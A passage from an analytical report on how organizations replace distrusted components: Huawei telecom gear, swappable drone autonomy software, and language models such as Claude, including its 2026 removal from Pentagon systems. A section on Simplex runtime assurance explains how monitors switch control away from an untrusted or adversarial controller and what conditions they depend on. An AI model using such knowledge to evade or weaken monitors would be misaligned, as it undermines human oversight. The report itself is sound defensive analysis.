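Here *n* is the number of design decisions in the module, and *σ* is its technical potential, which measures how widely new versions vary in value. One attempt at a new version is on average no better than the existing part, and its value has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. The owner makes *k* attempts at a cost of *C*(*n*) each. *Z* is the cost of changing other modules that depend on this one. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, describe *Q*(*k*) as the expected best result of *k* parallel attempts. Measured in standard deviations, and counting any result worse than the existing part as zero, *Q*(*k*) is about 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two, 0.89 for three and 1.05 for four.

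The city can use the formula to decide how many rival models to test. Of the $30,000 it would spend on moving, $25,000 is for testing a model and $5,000 is for adapting the prompts and the clause-lookup program. It pays for testing each candidate but pays for adaptation only once.

| Models tested | Total cost | Net value if the spread is $100,000 | Net value if the spread is $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
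| 1 | $30,000 | $9,900 | $49,800 |
| 2 | $55,000 | $13,100 | $81,200 |
| 3 | $80,000 | $8,800 | $97,600 |
| 4 | $105,000 | −$400 | $104,200 |

With a spread of $100,000, the city should test two models. If the spread doubles to $200,000, it should test four, and the value of being able to choose rises about eightfold. With a spread of only $50,000, even one test would cost more than its expected gain.

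Dividing a system into modules creates several such options instead of one. Suppose the value of one attempt to redesign the city's whole service has a standard deviation of $200,000. Before costs, the right to keep the better version is worth about $80,000. If engineers can split the service into four equal and independent modules, each has a standard deviation of $100,000, because the modules' variances add up to the variance of the whole. One attempt at each module is then worth about $160,000 in total. The total is higher because the owner can adopt a better model without also having to accept a worse index.

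The interfaces between modules cost money to build. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, add up the net option values of all the modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture. If the result is positive, the architecture is worth building. The cost of creating a modular architecture was one reason the B-52 radar program dropped its modular design.

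The cost of adapting other modules depends on where a part sits in the design. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, compare a computer's processor with its graphics card. A new processor usually requires a new motherboard, but the owner can replace the graphics card without changing anything else. A language model behind a gateway resembles the graphics card because it plugs into a standard interface, but it may be more like the processor if the prompts, checks and tools all depend on how that particular model behaves. Cai and Sullivan, in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, found that Baldwin and Clark's model leaves indirect effects out of the cost of replacing a module. These occur when one change forces a second and the second forces a third. For example, the city might change its citation format for the new model, then have to change the lookup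 program, and then the reviewers' screens. Owners who use Baldwin and Clark's formula without tracing these effects will overestimate what their modules are worth.

Distrust also changes the calculation, because the formula assumes that the owner can always keep the old part. If the city must remove its model, it has to accept the best candidate even if that candidate performs worse. With a spread of $100,000 and one candidate, the expected gain in performance falls from about $40,000 to zero, leaving the city $30,000 poorer on average. With two candidates, the expected gain is still about $56,000, just enough to cover the cost of testing both. A second candidate is therefore worth more to an owner who may have to remove a part in a hurry than to one who is only looking for an upgrade.

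Removing a supplier's equipment can be worth the cost even when performance suffers, but whoever pays for the removal may not be the one it protects. If a small phone company removes equipment that a foreign government might exploit, the company pays the whole switching cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. The company will probably keep the equipment unless someone else helps pay to replace it. This is the argument for subsidizing the switch, as Congress did for phone companies replacing Huawei equipment.

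### Removing Huawei in the United States

Many small American carriers had built their networks with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications manufacturers. Under a law that took effect in 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that poses a national security risk. The program is commonly called "rip and replace".

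Congress first provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (June 15, 2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, which left a gap of $3.08 billion. At first, carriers could count on only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the rest. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*, the agency has since repaid the loan with money from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.572 billion.

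The extra money reset the deadlines for removal. Carriers with two million or fewer customers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By mid-June, they had certified complete removal for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 percent, and had finished the program's final paperwork for only 12. By late May, the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, roughly 30 percent of the money available. Level 3 Communications, a larger company, received funding for just under 30 percent of its estimated costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

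More than six years after the law, many networks still contain the equipment it was meant to remove. Most of the carriers that missed the deadline got more time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reported that the FCC granted 26 companies extensions on a single day, although it had refused two requests in March because they lacked specific reasons. In August, the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026) asked carriers with extensions to confirm when they would finish and to explain any further delay.

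The reasons for the delay are mostly physical. In the latest round of 80 status updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, double the share six months earlier. About 15 percent reported labor shortages, 15 percent bad weather, and 11 percent problems with permits or access to sites. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* describes an Alaskan carrier that could not reach some of its sites over the winter and spring, another company that had a migratory bird's nest on a tower, and a third that said slow reimbursement was holding up a shipment from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker.

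Incompatible interfaces are not among the four main obstacles that the FCC lists. Better interfaces would not have made it easier for crews to work on towers in Alaska, though they might have eased the shortage of equipment by letting carriers buy from more companies. Carriers also knew for years what they had to remove but had funding for less than half the work. An AI owner should be able to move much faster, because replacing software doesn't require work on towers, but may likewise be ordered to remove a component without being given the money to replace it.

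Removal also has to be complete, which the FCC has had some trouble confirming. In May 2026 it proposed fining Stealth Communications Services $14,000 for refusing inspectors access to two premises. A broadband provider serving Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. An organization that removes an AI model similarly has to account for stored copies.

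The list of banned equipment is now in dispute. In September 2026, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill to give Congress more oversight of it (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

### The British deadlines

Britain allowed more time from the start. In July 2020 ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years. The minister responsible expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

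The immediate reason for removing Huawei was that US sanctions had disrupted its supply chain by cutting it off from American semiconductor technology. As a result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer manage the security risks of Huawei's products. An AI buyer could face the same problem if a supplier rebuilt its model in a way that made earlier tests irrelevant.

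The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) describes the orders that gave the ban legal force. The orders went to 35 operators and set several deadlines, two of them later than planned.

| Requirement | Original deadline | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No Huawei at sites significant to national security | January 28, 2023 | January 28, 2023 |
| No Huawei in the network core | January 2023 | December 31, 2023 |
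| Huawei limited to 35 percent of full-fiber access networks | July 2023 | October 31, 2023 |
| No Huawei in 5G networks | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The core of a phone network manages customers' connections and routes their traffic. Ministers gave operators more time to remove Huawei equipment from the core because the pandemic and equipment shortages had delayed a few of them, and rushing could have cut off customers. BT's chief executive had warned of outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*. The extension left distrusted equipment in some of the most sensitive parts of the network for up to eleven more months, but keeping the original deadline would have risked accidental failures.

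People outside government can't easily tell whether the operators are on schedule. The communications regulator, Ofcom, collects progress reports and passes them to the responsible minister. When asked whether the four largest mobile operators had met each requirement, Ofcom replied on April 28 that it did not hold that information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). In January, Tarre reported in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (2026) that replacement had taken longer than the industry expected. One connectivity specialist blamed the work for London's 5G falling behind that of other British cities, though planning rules and crowded networks may also have contributed.

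If operators meet the final deadline, Britain will have taken about seven and a half years to replace Huawei's equipment. Customers have noticed little, apart perhaps from slower 5G, because the old equipment has kept working. Leaving it in use for that long is acceptable if the danger is a possible future attack, but would not be if somebody were already using it to spy.

### Open RAN

The radio access network, or RAN, connects phones to the core. Each site has radio units on a mast and computers that process their signals. For a long time, only the equipment maker knew some details of how the two communicated, so an operator that wanted another company's computers usually had to send crews up the masts to replace the radios too. Open RAN is an effort to standardize this link and others so that operators can combine parts from different companies. Several large operators founded the O-RAN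 Alliance in 2018 to write the specifications.

Supporters of Open RAN promised more competition, lower prices and a way to avoid depending on Huawei or its two main Western rivals, Ericsson and Nokia. In 2021 the British government and the country's mobile operators set a goal of carrying 35 percent of mobile traffic over open and interoperable radio networks by 2030. Open RAN did help bring a different supplier into the replacement of Huawei equipment. Vodafone planned to use it at 2,500 sites in Wales and southwest England, many of which had Huawei equipment, with Samsung as a main supplier.

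But open radio interfaces came too late to make much difference to this removal, though they may help with the next one. BT had already chosen Ericsson to replace Huawei in its core. The O-RAN Alliance was two years old when Britain announced its ban, and Vodafone switched on its first site under the plan in 2022. By then the Huawei equipment was already in place, with Huawei's own links between radios and computers. A new open standard does not make existing equipment compatible if it was built to a closed one, so operators had to replace both the radios and the computers.

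Experience with Open RAN since then has been mixed. In late 2023 the American operator AT&T announced an Open RAN contract worth up to about $14 billion over five years, but most of the work went to Ericsson. AT&T gained an interface that would let it add other suppliers later, but it still depends heavily on one for now. Dish built a new American mobile network around Open RAN, which shows that the technology can run at scale. In 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of the network's radio spectrum, more because of debt, regulators and a shortage of customers than because of the interfaces.

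Older standards probably helped operators remove Huawei more than Open RAN did. The interface between a phone and a mobile network has been an international standard for decades, and so have important links between the radio network and the core. An operator could therefore replace a Huawei mast without asking its customers to buy new phones. These standards were in place before anyone distrusted Huawei, and every operator already used them.

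### Buying AI with a way out

Connecting to another company's language model is far cheaper than replacing a phone mast, yet established AI applications seldom change suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11 percent of teams had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50 to 25 percent in less than two years. Both findings would make sense if companies choose freely when they build something new and then mostly keep the supplier they chose. The theory of switching costs also predicts this pattern, since suppliers compete hardest for customers who have not yet committed.

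Buyers thus have the most bargaining power before they sign. Bright and colleagues recommend using it to secure exit terms, including the formats in which the supplier will export data, help with migration, and support during the transition. They also recommend that the government get unlimited rights to the data it supplies and to the source code, weights and training parameters of models trained on that data. A government can demand this when it commissions a model, but it is much less likely to get the weights of a rented foundation model that the supplier sells to everyone. When the city leaves, it can realistically take its documents, prompts, logs and, most usefully, a set of test questions with answers its own reviewers have approved.

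In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and told contractors to maintain "at least two qualified sources for critical program content", as Bright and colleagues recount. The rule came too late for the Pentagon's classified systems, which relied on a single model, Claude, in early 2026. It also leaves open what "qualified" means. A second model that is under contract but has never run with the real prompts and tools would still need months of revalidation.

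Civilian US agencies have their own rules in memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, through terms such as those on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent pricing. It covers solicitations from around the start of October 2025 and exempts national security systems. The memorandum sets no maximum time for leaving a supplier and does not require agencies to carry out a trial exit, so the protection depends largely on what each contracting officer writes into the contract.

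A separate executive order of July 2025 requires federal contracts for language models to comply with the administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier pays to decommission the model. This makes leaving cheaper for the agency when it ends the contract. Over the life of the contract it may save less than it seems to, because a supplier that expects to bear such costs can raise its price. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, the customer's total bill is the same whichever side formally pays for switching.

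The European Union's Data Act sets more exact time limits. Its switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025 and cover "data processing services", which essentially means cloud computing. A hosted language model will often qualify, though the act does not mention language models. Contracts may require no more than two months' notice before a switch begins. The supplier must then normally complete the transition within 30 days and keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier may take up to seven months but must explain why. The customer may extend the transition once, and then gets at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve its data.

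The standard periods add up to about 13 weeks, which is as long as revalidation alone took in the city's example and about a month less than its whole replacement. A customer that starts testing only after giving notice would therefore need an extension. However, the customer decides when to give notice, so it can test first.

Under the EU Data Act, suppliers may still charge customers for switching, but no more than it costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge at all. This exit fee is usually a small part of the switching cost, and the customer must still pay for new tests, new prompts and retraining. The right to export also excludes the supplier's intellectual property and trade secrets, so the customer can take its inputs and outputs but normally not the model. The act also places fewer obligations on suppliers of custom-built services, and in November 2025 the European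 Commission proposed exempting many older contracts for customized services from most of the switching rules.

### The case for depending on one supplier

Many organizations deliberately choose one supplier, and they may be right to. Engineers who work with a single model can tune prompts, tools and memory to it and use features that its rivals lack. A gateway built for many models tends to encourage applications that use only the features they all share. The supplier may also give better support to a large customer it expects to keep.

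Responsibility is also clearer with a single supplier. If one company built the city's whole service and it cites the wrong clause, the city knows which company is responsible. With separate suppliers for the index, the gateway and the model, each can blame the others, and the city may have to pay someone to determine who is at fault. Even Bright and colleagues, who strongly favor modular contracts, would usually give the integration risk to a single prime contractor or integrator. An owner that will never replace a part also has no reason to pay for the right to do so. Gamba and Fusari point out that splitting a well-understood design costs money and gains nothing unless at least one of the resulting modules improves.

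This argument holds as long as the supplier remains trustworthy. Once the owner suspects the supplier's own model, the supplier, which knows the system best, also has an interest in finding the fault elsewhere. The owner can avoid some of this problem and still keep the benefits of integration by letting one company run the service while keeping the interface documents and test questions itself, and by having a second model tested in advance.

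The two-year example gives a rough price for that insurance. If the city pays $25,000 to test a second model in advance, its remaining switching cost falls from $30,000 to $5,000. The supplier can then charge at most $105,000 in the second year, but it will also offer a first-year discount of only $5,000, so the city still pays it $200,000 over the two years. The test therefore saves nothing on price, but with one year left, the city can afford to leave once the expected harm exceeds $5,000. Without the test, the supplier could have kept the city by offering discounts until the harm reached $30,000.

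## Combat drones built to accept autonomy software from several companies

The US Air Force is having several companies prepare software for its new combat drones, which gives it alternatives before it needs them. The drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out missions on the pilots' instructions. The Air Force plans to have at least 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. The American companies General Atomics and Anduril make the first two types, whose prototypes are the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, respectively.

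Mission autonomy software decides what such a drone does on its mission, while separate software keeps it flying. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the drones, called it "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. If this works, the Air Force could drop software it no longer trusts and keep the aircraft, which cost up to about $30 million each.

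### How A-GRA divides the software

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines how mission autonomy software exchanges data and commands with the rest of the drone. The US government owns it, and the Air Force developed it with industry. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) calls it a "platform agnostic messaging standard", meaning that the messages keep the same form on any aircraft.

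A-GRA separates mission autonomy from flight autonomy, the software that handles basic flight functions and keeps the aircraft safe. Under the plan in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy, and another company can supply the mission autonomy.

Suppose a fighter pilot orders a drone to patrol an area and stay out of a zone to the north. The mission autonomy plans a route around the zone and sends it to the flight autonomy, which operates the engine and control surfaces and reports the aircraft's position and condition. Another company's mission autonomy might plan a different route, but it would send it in the same form, so the software that keeps the drone in the air would not change. Liu and Noble list acknowledgments, authorizations and status reports among the messages that pass between drones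 and their controllers. Their plans for the standard also cover managing zones, updating mission plans quickly and handling errors.

The Air Force published A-GRA as an open standard in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Developers also have a software kit and a test harness, a program that checks whether their software follows the standard. Liu and Noble report that engineers have reworked the harness so that it keeps up with revisions of A-GRA. Before that, a company could presumably have passed the tests for an outdated version.

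Experience with related standards suggests that following A-GRA will not make two pieces of autonomy software fully interchangeable. The CCA program also uses the Universal Command and Control Interface, a government-owned set of message definitions. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) leaves the choice of hardware, operating system, encoding and transmission method to each program. Liu and Noble acknowledge that programs have added their own extensions, so two systems that both use the standard may still need a translator between them. They plan to fix this with a common core of messages in the next version. The Air Force office that manages a third standard, Open Mission Systems, says in *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* that the standard offers "Plug and Talk" but does not guarantee "plug and play".

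Suppliers may also fall short of a standard they are trying to follow. In a communications project that Liu and Noble describe, four of five companies had not yet passed all 14 conformance tests. The fifth reported a perfect score, which an outside laboratory was still checking.

A-GRA still depends on the aircraft maker to integrate the autonomy software. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that Anduril and General Atomics are responsible for integrating mission autonomy into their aircraft. This dependence on the prime contractor falls short of the Department of War's own test of openness. Anduril also sells mission autonomy, so it may have to install a rival's program on its own aircraft. The published standard limits how much Anduril could hold back, but the Air Force would still need its help.

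The Air Force cannot replace the flight autonomy in the same way, because that software is closely tied to the aircraft. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California. General Atomics blamed "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The autopilot is part of the flight-critical software, so new mission autonomy would not have helped. General Atomics corrected its code, and test flights resumed after about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force could accept a fix from the original supplier because it had no reason to think the mistake was deliberate.

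### What the 2026 flights tested

The first reported flight of a CCA under another company's mission autonomy software took place in early February 2026. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, which is part of the defense company RTX. An operator on the ground activated Sidekick from a console and sent mission commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Sidekick was able to direct another company's aircraft through A-GRA, but a human chose the commands and nobody replaced Sidekick with another program.

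The YFQ-44A provided better evidence on February 24. It took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind, a complete mission autonomy program from the software company Shield AI, took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft in flight to its own complete program, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the drone landed.

The defense contractor Northrop Grumman has made similar swaps on Talon IQ, a test aircraft that carries a human pilot. In March, Hivemind flew a patrol and practiced engaging a target before Northrop's own program, Prism, took over again. In a more limited test in April, Prism stayed in control and loaded patrol skills from two software companies, Accelint and Applied Intuition (McDonald, 2026, *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*). This method would let an owner remove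 a patrol skill they distrusted, but not Prism itself, because Prism chose and loaded the skills.

| Flight in 2026 | Aircraft | Mission autonomy | What changed in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | YFQ-42A | Sidekick | Nothing |
| February 24 | YFQ-44A | Hivemind, then Lattice | The whole program |
| March | Talon IQ | Hivemind, then Prism | The whole program |
| April 15 | Talon IQ | Prism | Only the patrol skill |

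The flight tests were narrower than some accounts suggest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* states that Sidekick and Hivemind had both flown aircraft from both manufacturers, and the Air Force makes the same claim about the prototypes on its website. But in the same article, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that Hivemind had flown General Atomics' CCA in simulation. Its real flights for that company were on the MQ-20, an older drone. The article describes no flight of Sidekick on Anduril's aircraft. Bradley explained that the companies had to show in simulation that they could fly both drones, but there wasn't time to flight-test every combination.

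Switching programs on the February 24 flight was also much easier than replacing a program that has failed. Both programs were ready to run, both suppliers were cooperating, and Hivemind had finished its tasks normally when Anduril switched it off. The substitute also came from the company that had built the aircraft and knew it best. A failing program might instead hand over control halfway through a turn and pass on wrong positions for the other aircraft. For a harder test, the Air Force could make a program fail on purpose, refuse its supplier's help, and measure how long it takes to approve a substitute that has never flown on that aircraft.

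### How long an exchange takes

No published account seems to report how long the switch on February 24 took. Preparing a program for a new aircraft takes longer, and estimates range from hours to months, partly because they cover different work.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page gives the shortest estimate for swaps between aircraft, "in hours rather than months". Colonel John Dayton gave a similar figure in Taylor (2025), *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, where he said that A-GRA had cut one exchange from four months to under five hours. But that exchange took place in a laboratory and involved a human-machine interface, through which people monitor and direct the drone, rather than mission autonomy.

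Bradley estimated that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. Northrop and Shield AI stressed that Hivemind flew on Talon IQ after a single day of hardware-in-the-loop testing, The Aviationist (2026) reported. In this kind of testing, engineers run the software on real equipment connected to a simulated aircraft. The single day does not include the preparation before the test. Before Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A, an Anduril executive said his company had been working closely with Shield AI for "several months".

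A common interface can still save a lot of work when connecting a part is the slow step. Liu and Noble cite an Air Force estimate that a standard interface cuts the time needed to fit a weapon to an aircraft from 7.5 years to 1.5. Of the six years saved, 4.5 come from software development, one from writing interface documents, and only half a year from laboratory time. The savings therefore come mostly from connecting the weapon, as in the city's example, but here that step takes years rather than an hour.

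A-GRA may also shorten part of revalidation. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises mission software updates "without impacting airworthiness", an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. Liu and Noble promise only "reduced" impacts, which is easier to believe, since new mission software could still make the aircraft fly in untested ways. Because an airworthy drone can still attack the wrong target, the Air Force would have to test a replacement program's tactics as well as its effect on flight safety.

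Human pilots would need new training too. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the US Air Force Warfare Center, expects the drones' changing software to affect how the Air Force trains the pilots who direct them. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026. Like the city's reviewer, a pilot used to one program could be surprised when its replacement carries out the same order differently.

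### Six suppliers under contract

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts to both aircraft makers and named six companies that may supply mission autonomy: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds of development. The Air Force will keep one or two of them for the second round and choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

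The companies not chosen as the primary supplier will remain available, at least in principle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes an arrangement that lets the service order software licenses from any of the six companies over six years. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs. All six companies must keep their software compatible with A-GRA. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force also plans a large flying competition after three years and may then change its primary supplier.

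This is a stronger arrangement than the classified systems that relied on Claude alone, and Anduril's experience suggests that the companies are really competing. In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first group of drones. Anduril kept developing it, apparently with its own money, and by June Lattice was one of the three funded programs. However, a license is no evidence that a program works on a particular aircraft. A company that loses in 2027 may also spend less on keeping its software ready.

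Three autonomy programs and two aircraft make six combinations. When the Air Force awarded the contracts, public reports described real flights of three: Sidekick on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Hivemind and Lattice on Anduril's YFQ-44A. On that evidence, only the YFQ-44A had a substitute program that had already flown on it. Flying one more program on the YFQ-42A would have given it a substitute too, without the need to test every combination.

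As the main autonomy programs improve, a substitute must also be able to do more. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs had flown in formation for the first time, under Hivemind, and had practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. A program that can fly a single drone safely cannot yet replace one that coordinates several. If every drone in a formation runs the same program, they may all make the same mistake at once.

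### Keeping a system safe while it runs untrusted software

Even a fast software swap is too slow to prevent a collision a few seconds away. Runtime assurance addresses this danger with a monitor that switches control from an unverified component to a simpler, verified one before the system crosses a safety limit.

On the X-62A, a modified fighter jet in which the U.S. Air Force tests AI pilots, safety pilots on board serve as the monitor and the backup, and they can disengage the AI independently. The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight as too risky, and it credits this control with making the tests possible. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has nobody on board, and an operator on the ground may lose the radio link, so both the monitor and the backup have to be software.

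Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could install new, untrusted controllers in a running system without shutting it down. A controller is a program that reads sensors and sends commands to a machine many times a second. Simplex pairs the untrusted controller with a verified backup, and a monitor selects which one's commands reach the machine. The untrusted controller can be as complicated as its designers like, but the backup has to be simple enough that engineers can prove what it will do.

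Consider a vehicle driving toward a wall at 20 m/s. Its untrusted controller steers and sets the speed, while its backup can only brake, at 5 m/s². At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is:

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

A state is recoverable if the backup can still keep the vehicle safe, which here means that the vehicle's speed and distance from the wall leave it enough room to stop. A vehicle 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is no longer in a recoverable state, because it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes at once. The monitor must therefore act while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state, rather than wait for it to do something visibly dangerous.

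It must also allow for delay. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 4 m first. With *τ* as the delay, the backup must take over when the distance to the wall falls to:

*vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 4 + 40 = 44 m

If the monitor did not account for the delay and switched to the backup at 40 m, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 6 m/s. The monitor also has to recalculate the distance as the speed changes, since the backup must take over at 12 m if the vehicle is traveling at 10 m/s and at 96 m if it is traveling at 30 m/s.

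The 44 m figure assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. If the engine can accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s², it will reach 20.6 m/s before the brakes respond, and the backup must take over at about 46.5 m. A careful designer uses this larger figure, which depends on what the engine can do rather than what the controller is likely to do, and so protects against any controller, including one that an enemy has written.

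An aircraft has many more variables than speed and distance, such as its height, pitch and roll. For some of these problems, Simplex designers describe the recoverable states with a single inequality:

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ *c*

Here *x* is a list of the variables, measured as departures from a safe condition such as level flight, and *P* is a table of fixed weights. The left side combines them into one number, similar to height above the bottom of a bowl. Engineers choose *P* so that the backup always lowers this number, and *c* so that no state with a number below *c* breaks a safety limit. An aircraft that is inside the boundary when the backup takes over therefore stays inside it. The monitor only has to calculate the number and switch controllers early enough to allow for delay.

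Simplex makes replacement easier because the monitor, the backup and the proof of safety can all stay the same when the owner installs a new controller. The owner still has to find out whether the new controller works well, but can do so in the running system, with the backup ready to take over. If the new controller fails, the backup keeps the system safe while engineers connect another. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 airliner as an example of the same principle, because its main flight controller was new but its secondary one used control laws from the older 747.

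The protection works only if the monitor has sensor readings that the untrusted controller cannot change and enough computing power that the controller cannot take away. Engineers must also know how the machine behaves. If a wet road cuts braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 m to stop instead of 40, and a monitor set for a dry road will act too late. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its backup needs a safe place to circle or land and enough fuel to get there.

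A-GRA creates a natural place for a monitor, since the mission autonomy's requests pass through a known interface to reach the flight autonomy. Runtime assurance also requires engineers to define the limits, verify a backup and give the flight software authority to refuse a request. This could work well for height, speed, forbidden zones and distance from other aircraft, which engineers can write as equations. It would do much less to stop a drone from attacking a friendly aircraft, because equations in speed and position can't separate friends from enemies, and a backup can't recover a missile after the drone has fired it.

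Open-ended language tasks are even harder to monitor. Some of a language model's actions have clear limits that a simple program could enforce. If the city let its model pay invoices, the program could block any payment above $1,000 and send it to a clerk. But the model's main job is to answer questions about contracts, where a single "not" may separate a right answer from a wrong one. A program can confirm that clause 14(b) exists, but not that it allows a price rise. To check that, the monitor would have to interpret the contract, perhaps with a second language model, which would also need verifying.

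A suitable backup is also hard to find. A simple program could reliably return the relevant passages without an answer and leave the employee to interpret them. That is safer than a wrong answer, but it no longer does the job the city bought the model to do. Clerks could do the whole job, but they could not take over within 0.2 seconds, and the city would have to keep enough of them to handle every question the monitor stopped.

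## The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026

The Air Force is paying companies to prepare substitute software for its drones before it needs any. The Pentagon, by contrast, relied on Claude alone on its classified networks when it ordered the model's removal in early 2026, shortly before a war with Iran. Much of the public information about the removal comes from anonymous sources or from officials defending their own positions. Even so, the removal is probably the most fully documented case of a large organization replacing a language model that it had built its work around.

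### A dispute over permitted uses

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

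In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which military staff use commercial AI models. The Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never foresaw. The Pentagon held that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful military uses, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

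On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

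The stated reason for removing Claude was therefore its supplier's terms of use, not poor performance. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, also cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It says it has no remote "kill switch", and it contests the designation.

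News reports date the designation from late February to March 5 because the government acted in several steps. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* describes two letters that arrived the day after they were dated. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the appeals court that the formal determination took more than two weeks to reach the company.

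| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
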